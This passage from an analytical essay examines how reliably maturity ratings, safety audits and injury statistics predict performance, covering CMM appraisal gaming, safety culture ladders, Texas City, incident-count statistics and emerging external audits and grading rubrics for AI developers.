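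Buyers could partly correct for this by sending the same team to every bidder, so that a harsh team would be harsh to all of them. Random mistakes would remain, and Goldenson and colleagues warn that it is easy to read too much into small differences between suppliers.

### Whether the steps come in order

Safety culture ladders have been tested much less. Goncalves Filho and Waterson's *Maturity Models and Safety Culture* reviewed 41 publications from 2000 to early 2017. The main aim of 33 was to develop or adapt a model. Only 11 tested reliability in any form, and 18 reported no test of reliability or validity.

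More recent models are only a little better tested. *Safety culture maturity models in occupational safety and health* (Curti, Gallo and colleagues) found 12 new or adapted models in studies from 2021 to early 2024. Researchers had tested the reliability of five and validated two. *A Critical Review of Safety Culture Maturity Model Tools* (Mulyasari, Ciptomulyono and Sudiarno, 2023) reviewed 52 articles and also found that many of the tools needed better testing.

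One of the five tested models comes from *Creation of satisfactory safety culture by developing its key dimensions* (Tappura, Jääskeläinen and Pirhonen, 2022), which surveyed employees at two Finnish companies and received 289 replies. It found that safety training and the commitment of top managers, supervisors and other employees were all related to one another. This gives some support to treating safety culture as a single quality. But each employee answered all the questions at once, and someone who is happy at work may rate everything highly.

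Even if the parts of a safety culture do go together, organisations may not move through the levels in order. Goncalves Filho and Waterson criticise maturity scales for implying steady progress, because employees' beliefs about safety can improve and then slip back over short periods. They also found that few of the publications explained what would move an organisation from one stage to the next. They quote the safety researcher Andrew Hale, who said in 2006 that almost nothing was known about whether a company can move up such a scale. He called for studies that follow companies over time.

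Goncalves Filho and Waterson think maturity ladders are useful for getting employees to talk about safety, and suggest that the discussion may matter more to practitioners than the score. That is a good reason to hold the workshop, but it gives no reason to trust the resulting level.

The survey of the Dutch helicopter squadron by Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues shows another problem with the order of the levels. It included two items about breaking rules. The table gives a paraphrase of each level's description and the share of respondents who chose it.

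| Level | First item | Second item |
|---|---|---|
| Pathological | Nobody cares about the rules as long as they don't get caught (0%) | The mission comes first, even if it means breaking rules (6%) |
| Reactive | People can break rules unnoticed, especially long after the last incident (0%) | Rules are firm on paper, but managers bend them for operational advantage (32%) |
| Calculative | Breaking a rule is unacceptable, even if the rule seems wrong (19%) | Nobody may ever break a rule (0%) |
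| Proactive | Some departures are acceptable if people discuss them beforehand (19%) | Crews may break rules only for safety reasons (45%) |
| Generative | Crews are trusted to recognise when a rule may not fit (63%) | Every decision is about controlling risk, and crews are trusted to act safely (16%) |

Crews may break rules at the lowest and highest levels, but not at the middle one. The lowest and highest levels differ in why a crew breaks a rule and whether it controls the risk, but an observer who sees a pilot skip a procedure may not be able to tell which of the two levels the squadron is at. Whether a squadron becomes safer by moving from "never break a rule" to "use your judgement" probably depends on how good its crews' judgement is.

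The second item also shows why averaging levels can mislead. If the levels are numbered 1 to 5, the average answer is about 3.3, which rounds to calculative, a description nobody chose. Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues avoided this by using the most common answer, which was proactive, but that leaves out the third of respondents who said managers bend the rules.

### Weakest area or average

Averaging across areas raises a different problem, because strengths in some areas can make up for a serious weakness in another. Under a staged model, that weakness would hold down the whole rating. Many ladders use averages. At least four of the 17 studies that Curti and colleagues reviewed set the level from the average survey score, and some grades for AI developers are also averages across areas.

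The choice of rule can reverse the order of two organisations. Suppose an assessor scores two chemical plants from 1 to 5 in five areas:

| Area | Plant A | Plant B |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 5 | 3 |
| Incident reporting | 5 | 3 |
| Supervision of contractors | 5 | 3 |
| Emergency drills | 5 | 3 |
| Upkeep of pressure-relief valves | 1 | 3 |
| **Average** | **4.2** | **3.0** |
| **Weakest area** | **1** | **3** |

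Plant A has a much higher average rating but a much lower rating in its weakest area. Which plant is more likely to have a severe accident depends on how such accidents happen.

Suppose a failure in any one area can cause a disaster by itself, and the yearly chance of that is 5% for an area that scores 1, 0.5% for a 3 and 0.1% for a 5. Plant A then has about a 5.4% chance of a disaster each year, nearly all of it from the valves, while Plant B has about a 2.5% chance. Ranking the plants by their weakest area therefore gives the correct order, unlike ranking them by their average score.

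Now suppose the five areas act as layers of protection, so a dangerous event becomes a disaster only if all five fail. Suppose also that an area that scores 1 fails half the time, one that scores 3 fails 10% of the time and one that scores 5 fails 1% of the time. If the failures are independent, all five areas fail in one event in 200 million at Plant A and one in 100,000 at Plant B. In this case the average ranks the plants correctly, because Plant A's four excellent layers more than make up for its poor one.

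Real plants fall between these cases, but layers are seldom independent. A manager who cuts the maintenance budget may weaken several at once, and some hazards get past most of them. At the Karachi factory, good training could not have got workers through locked exits. The weakest-area rule is therefore usually safer for rare, severe accidents, particularly because there will be too few of them to show that an average is misleading.

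Requiring a firm to pass every area to earn a level has two drawbacks. It treats every area as equally important, so a plant with poor training records could get the same rating as one with faulty valves. It is also more sensitive to assessors' mistakes than an average would be. If a firm deserves to pass all 18 areas, and assessors wrongly fail each one 2% of the time, it has about a 30% chance of failing at least one and losing its level. If the rating were the share of areas passed, a single mistake would only lower it from 100% to 94%.

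An assessor could reduce both drawbacks by applying the weakest-area rule only to areas where one failure can cause a disaster, and checking those areas twice. An average would be enough for the other areas.

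## What happens when contracts depend on the rating

An honest assessor can rate a firm too high or too low. When a contract depends on the rating, the firm will dispute a rating that loses it work but accept one that is too high, so the errors left uncorrected tend to be overratings.

By the early 2000s, many contracts depended on CMM levels. The Defense Department wanted level 3 or its equivalent on its largest programmes, and Route Fifty's *Feds must weigh worth of vendors' CMM claims* reported in 2002 that a bidder without it had to submit a plan for managing the extra risk. Private buyers often wanted a higher level. In *Bursting the CMM Hype*, an investigation for CIO magazine (Koch, 2004), the chief information officer of the insurer Guardian Life said level 5 had become "a condition of getting into the game".

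A firm under this pressure can weaken the link between its rating and its results in four ways:

- It claims a level that no appraiser gave it, or that an appraiser sold to it.
- It has its best unit or projects appraised and advertises the result for the whole firm.
- It coaches its staff and tidies its records before the assessors arrive.
- It sincerely adopts the required practices, but in a way that changes its documents and leaves the work as it was.

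### Claims that buyers could not check

Around 1994, an appraiser to whom Koch's article gives the pseudonym Jane Smith visited a company that wanted to bid for defence contracts. She could tell from early discussions that it was at level 1. An executive asked her, "How much for a Level 2?" Smith walked out, but a second appraiser stayed, and the company got its rating. Ten years later, another appraiser told Koch that some Chinese consultancies were promising their clients a level and then expecting him to award it.

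Other firms claimed a level without an appraisal. In 2003, a Chicago company hired an offshore supplier that claimed to be at level 4 but had never had an assessment. The head of one Indian supplier said fewer than 10% of customers asked for proof of its level.

Customers who did ask had nowhere to check the answer. Route Fifty found 86 organisations claiming level 5 in 2002, compared with one that had reached it in 1993. Many more firms were using the model by 2002, so much of the increase may have been real. But the SEI kept the results it received from its authorised assessors confidential and would neither confirm nor deny the claims. Its spokesman said it could at most confirm that an authorised assessor had led an assessment.

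False claims make the rating less useful to buyers. Suppose real level 5 suppliers deliver two defects per thousand lines of code and everyone else delivers six. If a quarter of the firms advertising level 5 are lying, the advertised group averages three, and a buyer choosing from it gets a quarter less benefit than expected. A researcher using the SEI's confidential records wouldn't see this effect, because those records don't include firms that invented their level. A bought rating does more damage, because it is in the records and looks like any other.

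Humphrey was not surprised, and told Koch that when a lot of money depends on something as simple as a number, "someone's going to cheat". It is hard to say how many cheated. Koch relied on anecdotes, some from anonymous appraisers, who may compete with the people they accuse. The SEI acknowledged only one recent case in which an appraiser lost a licence, for improperly awarding a level 4. But it didn't monitor what firms claimed, so it would have missed most false claims.

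### One good unit

Companies apparently exaggerated how much of their business a genuine level covered much more often than they invented a level. All the service companies Koch interviewed said their level applied to the whole company, although appraisers had examined only 10% to 30% of their projects.

The companies argued that a few projects should show how all the others work, because the CMM requires a single process across the organisation from level 3 upwards. This would be reasonable if the firms had not been changing so quickly. Some Indian suppliers were adding 50 to 60 developers a week, or more than 5,000 in two years, and firms also bought other companies that no appraiser had visited. A firm could go on claiming its old level indefinitely, although most of the experts Koch consulted thought a rating more than two years old was probably out of date.

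Lloyd Mosemann, a former Air Force official, said in 2002 that virtually every large defence contractor had at least one organisation at maturity level 4 or above, yet less mature organisations still developed most of the Defense Department's software. He blamed programme managers for not insisting that the part of the company doing the work be at level 3. By then Mosemann worked for a large contractor with a level 5 subsidiary, so he had some interest in stricter requirements.

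In these cases the rating may be accurate for the unit that earned it, but a different unit writes the buyer's software. A study that compares each unit's rating with its own defects, as Harter and colleagues did, could therefore find a strong link even if the buyer finds none.

A firm can also steer appraisers towards its better projects. Suppose ten of a firm's 40 projects follow the level 5 practices and the appraisers examine four. If the firm chooses the four, it can pick from those ten and pass. If someone else draws them at random, the chance that all four come from those ten is about 1 in 435. Random sampling is less likely to catch a firm with fewer bad projects. If 30 of the 40 projects followed the practices, the firm would still pass about 30% of the time, and a buyer would have a one in four chance of getting a project that didn't follow them.

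### Rehearsed answers

The original 1987 questionnaire was easy to prepare for. Jesse Martak, who ran a development group at the defence contractor Westinghouse, told Koch that his people "knew how to work the system". In 1991 the SEI replaced the questionnaire with a detailed model and sent trained lead appraisers to check that firms were doing what they said. Martak warned his managers that they could not fool a good appraiser. He later became a lead appraiser, so he may judge appraisers generously, but he had also worked at a firm being assessed.

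Firms kept trying to influence their ratings. *Can you trust software capability evaluations?* (O'Connell and Saiedian, 2000) describes contractors who distorted the results by giving deliberately vague or overly detailed answers, offering unsuitable sample projects and coaching their staff. The paper concludes that the ratings could be misleading but that the process was worth improving.

On an appraisal team, the lead appraiser typically worked with three to seven of the firm's own employees, who had to report on their colleagues while their employer hoped for a particular level. The lead appraiser could also be one of the firm's employees.

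Even a good firm may coach its staff for an appraisal. David Constant, a lead appraiser, once found that managers had told every developer what to say. He stopped the interviews and from then on waited until just before each session to name the people he wanted to see. The firm turned out to be very good, and he thought it would easily have earned its level without coaching.

How badly rehearsal distorts ratings depends on which firms do the most of it. If every firm gains about the same from rehearsing, the ratings end up too high but still rank firms in roughly the right order. The ranking becomes unreliable if weak firms rehearse hardest because they have the most to lose. Constant's case doesn't fit that pattern, but it is only one firm.

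### Real documents, unchanged work

Paper compliance is the hardest problem to detect because nobody has to lie. Rick Harris, who managed application development at General Motors' OnStar division, found that a manager at a level 5 supplier didn't know how to write a software test plan. Harris's staff had to train the manager. On another occasion, a level 5 supplier fell far behind schedule without telling Harris. A level 2 process should prevent both problems. The suppliers may have had good procedures that these teams ignored, or appraisers may never have looked at these teams.

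An SEI official, Jay Douglass, accepted that a level 5 organisation could produce software that "might be garbage", but said a higher level significantly reduces a buyer's risk. Koch cites one survey that casts some doubt on that reduction. Reasoning, a company that inspects software automatically, examined 89 applications. On average, code from companies that reported a CMM level had as many defects as code from companies that didn't, and level 5 companies had higher defect rates than anyone else. Reasoning then sent the code back for repairs and tested it again, and only the CMM companies' code had improved.

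Perhaps the CMM companies were no better at avoiding defects but had good routines for handling them once reported, which would still be useful to a customer. However, the companies stated their own levels, so some firms in the level 5 group may have exaggerated, and this could explain a high defect rate there. The survey also counted flaws in code rather than failures in use.

A detailed appraisal report could help a buyer tell whether a company does good work or only has good paperwork. Lead appraisers had to write up their findings, including areas for improvement, but the SEI set no standard format. One appraiser said companies made her compress the findings into shallow slides that skipped important details.

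### What the model's owners changed

The SEI didn't want to police the claims. Humphrey asked what making the SEI a governing body would solve, since buyers would still have to do their own checks. He was right that no certificate can replace those checks, but buyers can't check much while the results are confidential.

The SEI and its successors did change a good deal when they replaced the CMM with CMMI, and afterwards.

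| Problem under the CMM | Change | What a firm can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers couldn't check a claim | The model's owners publish appraisal results, and buyers can ask for an appraisal number | Rely on buyers not checking |
| A firm could claim its level forever | Ratings now have an expiry date | Grow or reorganise before that date |
| Firms advertised a level for units that nobody had examined | The appraiser files a disclosure statement listing the units and projects examined | Leave the details out of its marketing |
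| Firms put forward their best projects | Someone other than the firm draws the sample | Choose which unit to submit |
| Some appraisers were careless or corrupt | Appraisers need more training, and the SEI began to review every appraisal for irregularities | Look for a lenient appraiser |

These changes deal with false claims and hand-picked projects much better than with paper compliance. Random sampling doesn't help if every project has well-kept records but poor practices. The newer requirement to report performance might help, although firms can choose objectives they expect to meet.

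There is little evidence that the reforms worked. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of how well levels predicted defects before and after them. The history of the 1991 reform is discouraging. It stopped firms from passing by filling in a form, but Koch was still finding bought and exaggerated ratings 13 years later. A direct test would be fairly cheap. The model's owners could send a second team, not paid by the firms or told their original levels, to reassess a random sample of rated firms and see how often it reached the same result.

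By 2006, Defense Department guidance had also stopped asking contractors for maturity level 3, partly because so many had reached it and partly because officials had wanted firms to improve rather than pursue a rating. An Army software centre tried appraising contractors after awarding a contract, with government staff on the appraisal team. The contract went to a group of companies, and the centre's staff pointed out that the companies' earlier ratings gave little indication of how they would work together.

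A contractor that has already won the contract has less reason to make its practices look better than they are, and the appraisers can examine the people who will do the work. But the buyer learns about a serious weakness only after signing. The centre's staff also suggested linking the contractor's fee to the findings. That might encourage improvement, but it would bring back much of the motive to hide problems.

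### Safety audits

Safety auditors face the same pressures, and their critics have concentrated on paper compliance. *Weighing the pig never made it heavier* (2011), an Australian paper, argues that auditing safety management systems has become a ritual that people should at least treat with caution. It accepts that fraud, honest errors and personal relationships can spoil any audit. It then adds five failures it found in safety audits:

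- Workers take little part.
- The firm produces paperwork for the sake of the audit.
- Managers pursue the audit score instead of safety.
- People are confused about the criteria.
- Auditors lack independence or skill.

*How audits fail according to accident investigations* (Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae, 2024) notes that few researchers have studied how well safety audits perform, and examines what investigators mean when they blame an accident partly on poor auditing. One well-known example is the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery. The independent panel that later reviewed BP's US refineries was concerned that the company's audits focused on whether the required systems were in place, and much less on whether those systems made the refineries safer. Accident investigations can explain how a particular audit failed, but they can't establish the failure rate of audits in general.

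In *Audit masquerade*, Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae also studied what firms fix after an audit. According to Peter Bateman of the safety magazine Safeguard, Hutchinson found that audits were not effective at detecting the weak signals that warn of disaster, and so were more a source of comfort than a way to find serious problems. For example, if an auditor notices that a crane's inspection form has no signature, the firm can resolve the finding by getting someone to sign the form, even if nobody inspects the crane.

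Some audit findings lead to no action at all. HSM's *Why safety audits fail*, a trade magazine article, describes expensively bound audit reports left in cupboards, with the columns for who should act and by when still blank. It gives no figures for how common this is. In an interview on the podcast The Safety of Work, Hutchinson partly blamed politics, because audits involve "vested power and conflicting interests". An auditor who depends on a site manager for access, and perhaps for next year's contract, has reasons to report a missing signature but leave out the manager's habit of postponing repairs.

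This seems to conflict with the 20% reduction in injuries and illnesses that Viswanathan and colleagues found at certified workplaces, some of which presumably wanted the certificate to please customers. Both findings could be right, because a safety system may prevent many ordinary injuries even if its annual auditor would miss the warning signs of an explosion. The critics have not shown that audited firms have as many accidents as others.

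Safety culture ladders are probably easier to distort than audits of a management system, because they depend more on what employees are willing to tell an assessor. Construction clients in the Netherlands have still used ladder certificates in their tenders. The clearest warning in the Dutch helicopter squadron's survey, that safety reports changed nothing, came from people who answered anonymously and had no contract at stake. Many people would keep that opinion to themselves if their employer's next project depended on the result.

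Clients could find out whether the certificates help by comparing the accident rates of bidders that moved up a certificate level with those of similar bidders that didn't, both before and after tenders began to reward higher levels. If the link between higher levels and fewer accidents weakened after that, the reward would be a likely reason.

### Outside auditors for AI developers

AI developers have agreed to outside checks on their safety practice. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's name for AI) with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI.

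The accord calls for four layers of checks (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). A company sets up controls to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they break into other systems. An internal team checks that the controls work, and then an independent external auditor or evaluator assesses them. An independent committee of the board oversees this work and makes sure that the company fixes any problems. The accord is not a maturity rating, since it has no levels and doesn't rank the companies.

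The accord set no dates, but the companies agreed to some in early December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls and, if possible, convene the board committee to check compliance |

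A company that misses a date breaks no law. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves. A good audit could still help a company, because customers may rely on it when choosing a supplier. According to the accord, governments might also eventually turn its measures into law, and a run of favourable reports would help anyone arguing that no law is needed. The companies therefore have some of the same motives as a contractor seeking level 3, though no contract depends on the result.

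The accord's rules for auditors are much looser than the 1995 CMM rules for appraisers. The CMM rules required a team with at least 25 years of combined experience and several sources for each observation, and firms still found ways to mislead appraisers. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to audit, what makes an auditor independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could both keep the commitment with audits of very different quality.

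Desai is particularly concerned that customers might take a favourable report as approval of the whole system when a major risk falls outside what the auditor agreed to examine. Software buyers similarly took one unit's level as the whole firm's. An auditor that helped to design the controls would also be judging its own work. Desai's firm sells AI audits and would probably benefit from stricter qualifications, but her description of the gap matches Mascellino's account of the accord.

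A second commentary by an auditor, Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), argues that a credible market would also keep careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. Jane Smith's experience supports this. She refused to sell a rating and lost the business to the appraiser who stayed in the room.

AI audits may also go out of date faster than CMM ratings did. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. A firm had probably changed two years after receiving its CMM level, but an AI developer may replace an audited model within months. An audit of the developer's controls should stay valid longer than a test of one model, if the developer applies the same controls to the next model.

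Some of the arrangements may work well. Chen (2026), in *Anthropic picks Accenture for third-party AI safety evaluations*, reported that Anthropic chose the consultancy Accenture for outside safety evaluations before signing the accord, so at least one company did not wait for the deadline. But Stan notes that the auditors have no set date to finish their work. A company could hire an auditor on 31 December and hold its board meeting a month later, before the auditor had any findings for the board to discuss.

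## Why incident counts can mislead

Better auditing would make ratings more accurate, but testing a rating also requires an accurate count of incidents. A bad count can make a sound rating look useless, or the reverse. A study of hospital nurses showed that this can happen even when nobody cheats.

### The best units recorded the most errors

In the early 1990s, Amy Edmondson joined Harvard researchers studying errors in giving drugs to hospital patients. Trained investigators counted the errors, while she measured how well each nursing unit worked together. In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, Edmondson (1996) reports that she expected the better-led units to have fewer errors, but across eight units, detected error rates were higher where staff thought more highly of their nurse manager and their unit. According to CIO Insight's *Organizational Behavior*, the best units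 appeared to make more than ten times as many errors as the worst.

Edmondson thought that a detected error rate depends on both how many errors people make and how willing they are to report them, and that willingness may matter more where errors have serious consequences. A second researcher then interviewed and observed staff in the eight units without knowing her results or hypotheses. In the two units with the most reported errors, nurses said that it was normal to document mistakes and that they weren't afraid to tell the manager. Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* (2001) describes the other extreme, in which a nurse was "made to feel like a two-year-old" after making a mistake.

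This explanation is probably right, but it may not account for the whole gap. If every unit made errors at the same rate, the unit with the lowest reported rate must have left at least 90% of its errors unreported, even if the unit with the highest rate reported every error. Nurses in the units that reported most also mentioned how toxic their drugs were, so those units may have had more difficult work. Eight units are too few to tell how much each explanation contributed.

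The number of recorded incidents is the true number multiplied by the share that people report. Suppose a firm improves its safety culture, and its true incidents fall from 100 to 75 a year. Staff also become more willing to speak up, so the share they report rises from 40% to 70%. Recorded incidents then rise by 31%, from 40 to 52.5, even though true incidents fell by 25%. If the share reported had risen only to 53%, the recorded number would have stayed at about 40 and shown no improvement.

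A firm's reported incident count can just as easily fall without any improvement in safety. If a firm has 100 incidents every year and the share reported falls from 70% to 40%, its reported count falls by 43%.

Outside hospitals, under-reporting also varies between employers. Probst (2015), in *Organizational Safety Climate and Supervisor Safety Enforcement*, surveyed 1,238 employees in 33 organisations about accidents they had not reported. The way supervisors enforced safety predicted how much went unreported. The organisation's safety climate did too, but less consistently. This makes it harder to test climate surveys against injury records, because climate may affect both how many injuries happen and how many are recorded.

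Incident counts can make highly rated firms look more or less safe than they are, depending on what the rating rewards. Hudson's ladder gives higher ratings to firms that are open about incidents, so its best firms may look worse than they are. NOSA's stars gave companies a reason to record fewer injuries, which could make them look safer than they were.

### How much of an injury rate is luck

Even a firm that reports everything will have good and bad years by chance. The usual American measure is the total recordable incident rate, which covers work injuries and illnesses that need more than first aid:

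Rate = recordable incidents × 200,000 / hours worked

Because 100 full-time employees work about 200,000 hours a year, a rate of 1.0 means that about one worker in 100 has a recordable incident each year. Clients use this rate to choose contractors, and companies use it to judge managers.

Suppose a firm with 100 workers has an average of one incident a year over the long run. If incidents are independent, it will have none in 37% of years, one in another 37%, two in 18% and three or more in 8%. A manager could be rewarded for a year without incidents and blamed for the next year's results, even though the underlying risk had not changed.

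*The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance* (Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues, 2021) compares two larger firms. Company B has seven incidents in 980,000 hours, a rate of 1.4. Company C has 24 in six million hours, a rate of 0.8. B's rate is nearly twice C's, but their 95% confidence intervals, the ranges of true rates that fit the data reasonably well, overlap. B's runs from 0.69 to 2.95 and C's from 0.54 to 1.19. If the two firms were equally safe, a gap at least this large would still arise nearly one time in five.

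Hallowell and his co-authors analysed 15 years of monthly records from ten construction companies. Their best model predicted a company's incident rate in only 2% to 4% of trials, so they describe the rate as 96% to 98% random. They needed at least 100 months of data, more than eight years, before past rates predicted future ones reasonably well.

The percentage is easy to misread, because even a very stable firm would be hard to predict if a successful prediction meant getting the exact figure. A firm that averages 100 incidents a year will record its most likely number in only about 4% of years, yet a forecast of "between 80 and 120" would nearly always be right. The paper also reports 3.26 trillion hours of work, which can't be correct for ten companies, because it would take about 109 million full-time workers to work that many hours in 15 years.

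The confidence intervals don't depend on these data, and anyone can recalculate them. The researchers also had some reason to want a different answer, since several of their own earlier studies had used the recordable rate to measure which safety practices work. (The construction and energy companies that paid for the research may have liked this answer better, because clients judge them by their rates.)

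### How many incidents a test needs

A researcher can still test a rating by combining incidents from many firms, but must work out how many incidents the test needs in total.

Suppose highly rated firms and other firms have worked the same number of hours, and expect *a* and *b* incidents. The researcher compares the two rates by taking the logarithm of their ratio, which has a standard error of about

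√(1/a + 1/b)

In a two-sided test at the 5% level, the result is significant if the logarithm is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. To have an 80% chance of getting that far, the true value has to be about 2.8 standard errors from zero (1.96 + 0.84). If R is the true ratio of the two rates, this works out as

Total incidents needed ≈ 7.85 × (1 + R)² / (R × (ln R)²)

For a rate that is 25% lower, R is 0.75 and the total is about 390 incidents, roughly 221 in the worse group and 166 in the better one. For a halved rate, the total is about 75. The table also gives the worker-years needed to reach each total, for injuries at one per 100 workers a year and for deaths at 1.28 per 10,000, the South African manufacturing rate that Hedlund used. Both rates apply to the worse group.

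| True difference between the groups | Incidents needed in total | Worker-years needed, counting injuries | Worker-years needed, counting deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% lower | 75 | 10,000 | 770,000 |
| 25% lower | 390 | 44,000 | 3.5 million |
| 10% lower | 2,800 | 300,000 | 23 million |

Several years of data from a few medium-sized companies could therefore be enough to show that a better rating is associated with half as many injuries. Showing that it is associated with 25% fewer deaths would require data from a large part of a country's industry. The 29 deaths in Hedlund's data were too few to compare one star rating with another, even if the better rating halved the risk.

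These figures are also minimums. They assume that incidents are independent, but a fire that burns 20 people adds 20 injuries to the count and is evidence of only one failure. Under-reporting raises the requirement further, because if workers report 40% of incidents, about 975 must occur for a study to record 390.

Small studies can hide a real difference or exaggerate it. If higher ratings truly go with 25% fewer incidents, a study with 60 incidents has only about a 20% chance of a significant result. About four out of five such studies would therefore seem to show that the rating doesn't predict incidents. The rest would exaggerate the difference, because with 60 incidents it has to be about 40% to be significant. If researchers publish mainly their significant results, readers will mostly see studies that report differences of about 40% or more.

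### Good injury figures at Texas City

Even a large and accurate count can mislead if it covers the wrong events. On 23 March 2005, explosions and fires at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured 180. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's investigation report, *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), found that the refinery's recordable injury rate before the explosion was a third of the industry average. In July 2004, the refinery's managers had told a visiting executive that the rate was the "best ever".

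The explosion happened while workers were restarting a unit after maintenance. They pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower for more than three hours without letting any out. The gauge wrongly showed the level falling, and a separate high-level alarm failed to go off. Liquid overflowed and shot out of a vent stack that had no flare to burn it safely. It formed a cloud of vapour, which an idling pickup truck probably ignited. All the dead were contractors working in or around temporary trailers, some as close as 121 feet to the drum beneath the stack.

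Careful habits can prevent falls and cuts, but preventing fires, explosions and chemical releases (process safety) depends much more on design and maintenance. To encourage careful habits, staff at Texas City recorded 48,000 observations of one another's behaviour at work in 2004, but these didn't usually cover process safety.

The injury rate was also a poor guide to deaths. Three workers died at the refinery in 2004. The official American rate leaves deaths out, and BP's version counted a death the same as any other injury. BP's executives considered intervening further at the refinery but decided against it because injury rates had improved. The independent panel that also criticised BP's audits found that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for a sign of acceptable process safety, according to Fox News' *Report Cites Unsafe Conditions at BP Refineries Before Deadly Texas City Explosion*.

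Some of the good figures may not have been accurate either. The injury rate was the only safety measure in the refinery's bonus plan for 2003–2004, and the site's 2005 plan listed "not reporting all incidents in fear of consequences" as a risk. The unit that exploded had eight earlier serious releases from the same stack. Three didn't appear in any BP database, and BP investigated only two of the eight as safety incidents.

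An assessment of the refinery's safety culture gave a much better warning. In late 2004 the Telos Group, a consultancy, surveyed 1,080 employees and interviewed 112. Its report, delivered two months before the explosion, described "an exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents". Workers thought managers worried too much about seat belts and too little about disasters. Anyone who compared this assessment with the injury rate in January 2005 would have concluded that the assessment was wrong.

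Like the Dutch helicopter squadron, Texas City is a single case that researchers know about because of an accident, so it can't settle whether culture assessments predict accidents. But it does show that a site with a very low injury rate can still be at serious risk of disaster.

Hallowell and colleagues found no association between recordable injury rates and deaths across their ten companies. They take this as evidence against the "safety pyramid", an old theory that minor and fatal injuries have the same causes and occur in fixed proportions. However, their argument about chance applies even more to deaths than to injuries, so they could easily have missed a moderate association. Their result is a good reason not to assume that fewer injuries means fewer deaths, but it is weaker evidence that the two are unrelated.

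Researchers who care about disasters can count the failures that tend to come before them. At Texas City, leaks and other losses of containment rose 52%, from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004, while the injury rate was improving. That rise is far too large to be chance, though fuller reporting could explain part of it. The refinery's computer records were even better evidence, because they didn't depend on anyone's willingness to report a problem. They showed that in over three-quarters of the tower's startups in the previous five years, the liquid had risen above the range that the gauge could measure. No operator had reported this, and no manager had checked the records.

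### Dangerous firms and safe firms

The last problem is that firms with different ratings often do different work. In the Spanish survey, for example, certificates were more common in industries with more accidents.

Suppose offices have one injury per 100 workers a year and foundries have ten. In the first row of the table, highly rated firms have a 25% lower injury rate in both industries, but 80% of their workers are in foundries, compared with 20% at other firms. In the second row, the rating makes no difference to the injury rate in either industry, and 20% of workers at highly rated firms are in foundries, compared with 80% at other firms.

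| What is true | Injuries per 100 workers, highly rated firms | Injuries per 100 workers, other firms |
|---|---|---|
| The rating goes with 25% fewer injuries in each industry | 6.2 | 2.8 |
| The rating makes no difference | 2.8 | 8.2 |

A researcher who ignored the type of work would conclude that the useful rating doubles injuries and the useless one cuts them by two-thirds. A larger sample, even one of a million workers, would not correct this error and would make the wrong conclusions look more certain.

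*The relationship between safety climate and injury rates across industries* (2006), a study of 33 companies, notes that earlier research on safety climate had rarely controlled for differences in hazard between industries. The study measured injuries as insurance claims per 100 employees, per 100,000 hours worked and per million dollars of payroll. The choice of measure can change how firms compare. If two firms have the same hours and the same number of claims, but one pays double the wages, that firm will have half as many claims per dollar of payroll.

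Accidents can also affect which sites inspectors visit. In the 20 years before the explosion, the US workplace safety regulator made only one planned process safety inspection at Texas City. Its other visits there followed accidents, complaints or referrals. If inspectors visited other refineries for similar reasons, a simple comparison would show more deaths at the refineries they visited most, even if every visit made a refinery safer.

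### Which errors hide an effect and which create one

Each of these errors can work in either direction, depending on the circumstances.

| Source of error | It hides a real effect when | It creates a false one when |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Highly rated firms report more of their incidents | Highly rated firms report fewer, perhaps to protect a bonus or certificate |
| Chance | A study has too few incidents | Researchers run many small studies and publish the striking results |
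| Severity | The practices prevent explosions, but the count is mostly cuts and falls | The practices prevent cuts and falls, and readers assume that they also prevent explosions |
| Exposure and selection | Firms with dangerous work earn the higher ratings | Firms with safe work earn them |

A flawed count can sometimes support a conclusion if we know the direction of the error. Beus and colleagues found fewer recorded incidents in workgroups with a better safety climate. If those groups also reported their incidents more fully, as the nurses in Edmondson's study did, the true difference is larger than the recorded one, provided the groups did similar work.

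The 20% reduction in injuries at certified American workplaces is less certain, because employers supplied the figures. If reporting at those workplaces fell from 90% of injuries to 72% and stayed the same elsewhere, that would produce the whole reduction. Researchers could check this by comparing the employers' figures with workers' insurance claims or hospital records, which employers have less power to change.

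## How AI developers are graded

Outside bodies have produced several AI safety ratings in the last few years. Most are safety grades, and only one, a version of CMMI for AI, is a staged model. Some graders read what a company has promised, while others look at what it has done or test its models.

### A rubric for safety frameworks

The grading began with safety frameworks, documents in which developers of the most capable ("frontier") AI explain which catastrophic risks they watch for, how they test for them and what they will do if a model turns out to be dangerous. Anthropic published one in September 2023, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and a smaller company called Magic followed within a year. Another 13 companies promised to publish their own at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

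*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes seven criteria and 21 more specific indicators. Graders mark each criterion from A (gold standard) to F (substandard). The criteria cover whether a framework would keep risks acceptable if the company followed it, whether the company is likely to follow it, and whether outsiders can assess both.

Under the rubric, graders must ask whether a clear causal path leads from the company's tests and safeguards to lower risk, and whether experiments or case studies support that path. Alaga and colleagues warn that scientific evidence often won't exist yet. They accept expert agreement as a substitute, but consider it weaker because the experts may be biased. A strict grader would therefore have to mark down most frameworks on this criterion, however well written they are.

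They suggested that graders could be outside researchers answering a survey, experts who revise their grades after a workshop, or auditors with access to confidential information. They also expected graders to disagree, because many of the criteria are hard to measure objectively and the six grades are hard to tell apart.

### Nine companies and seven reviewers

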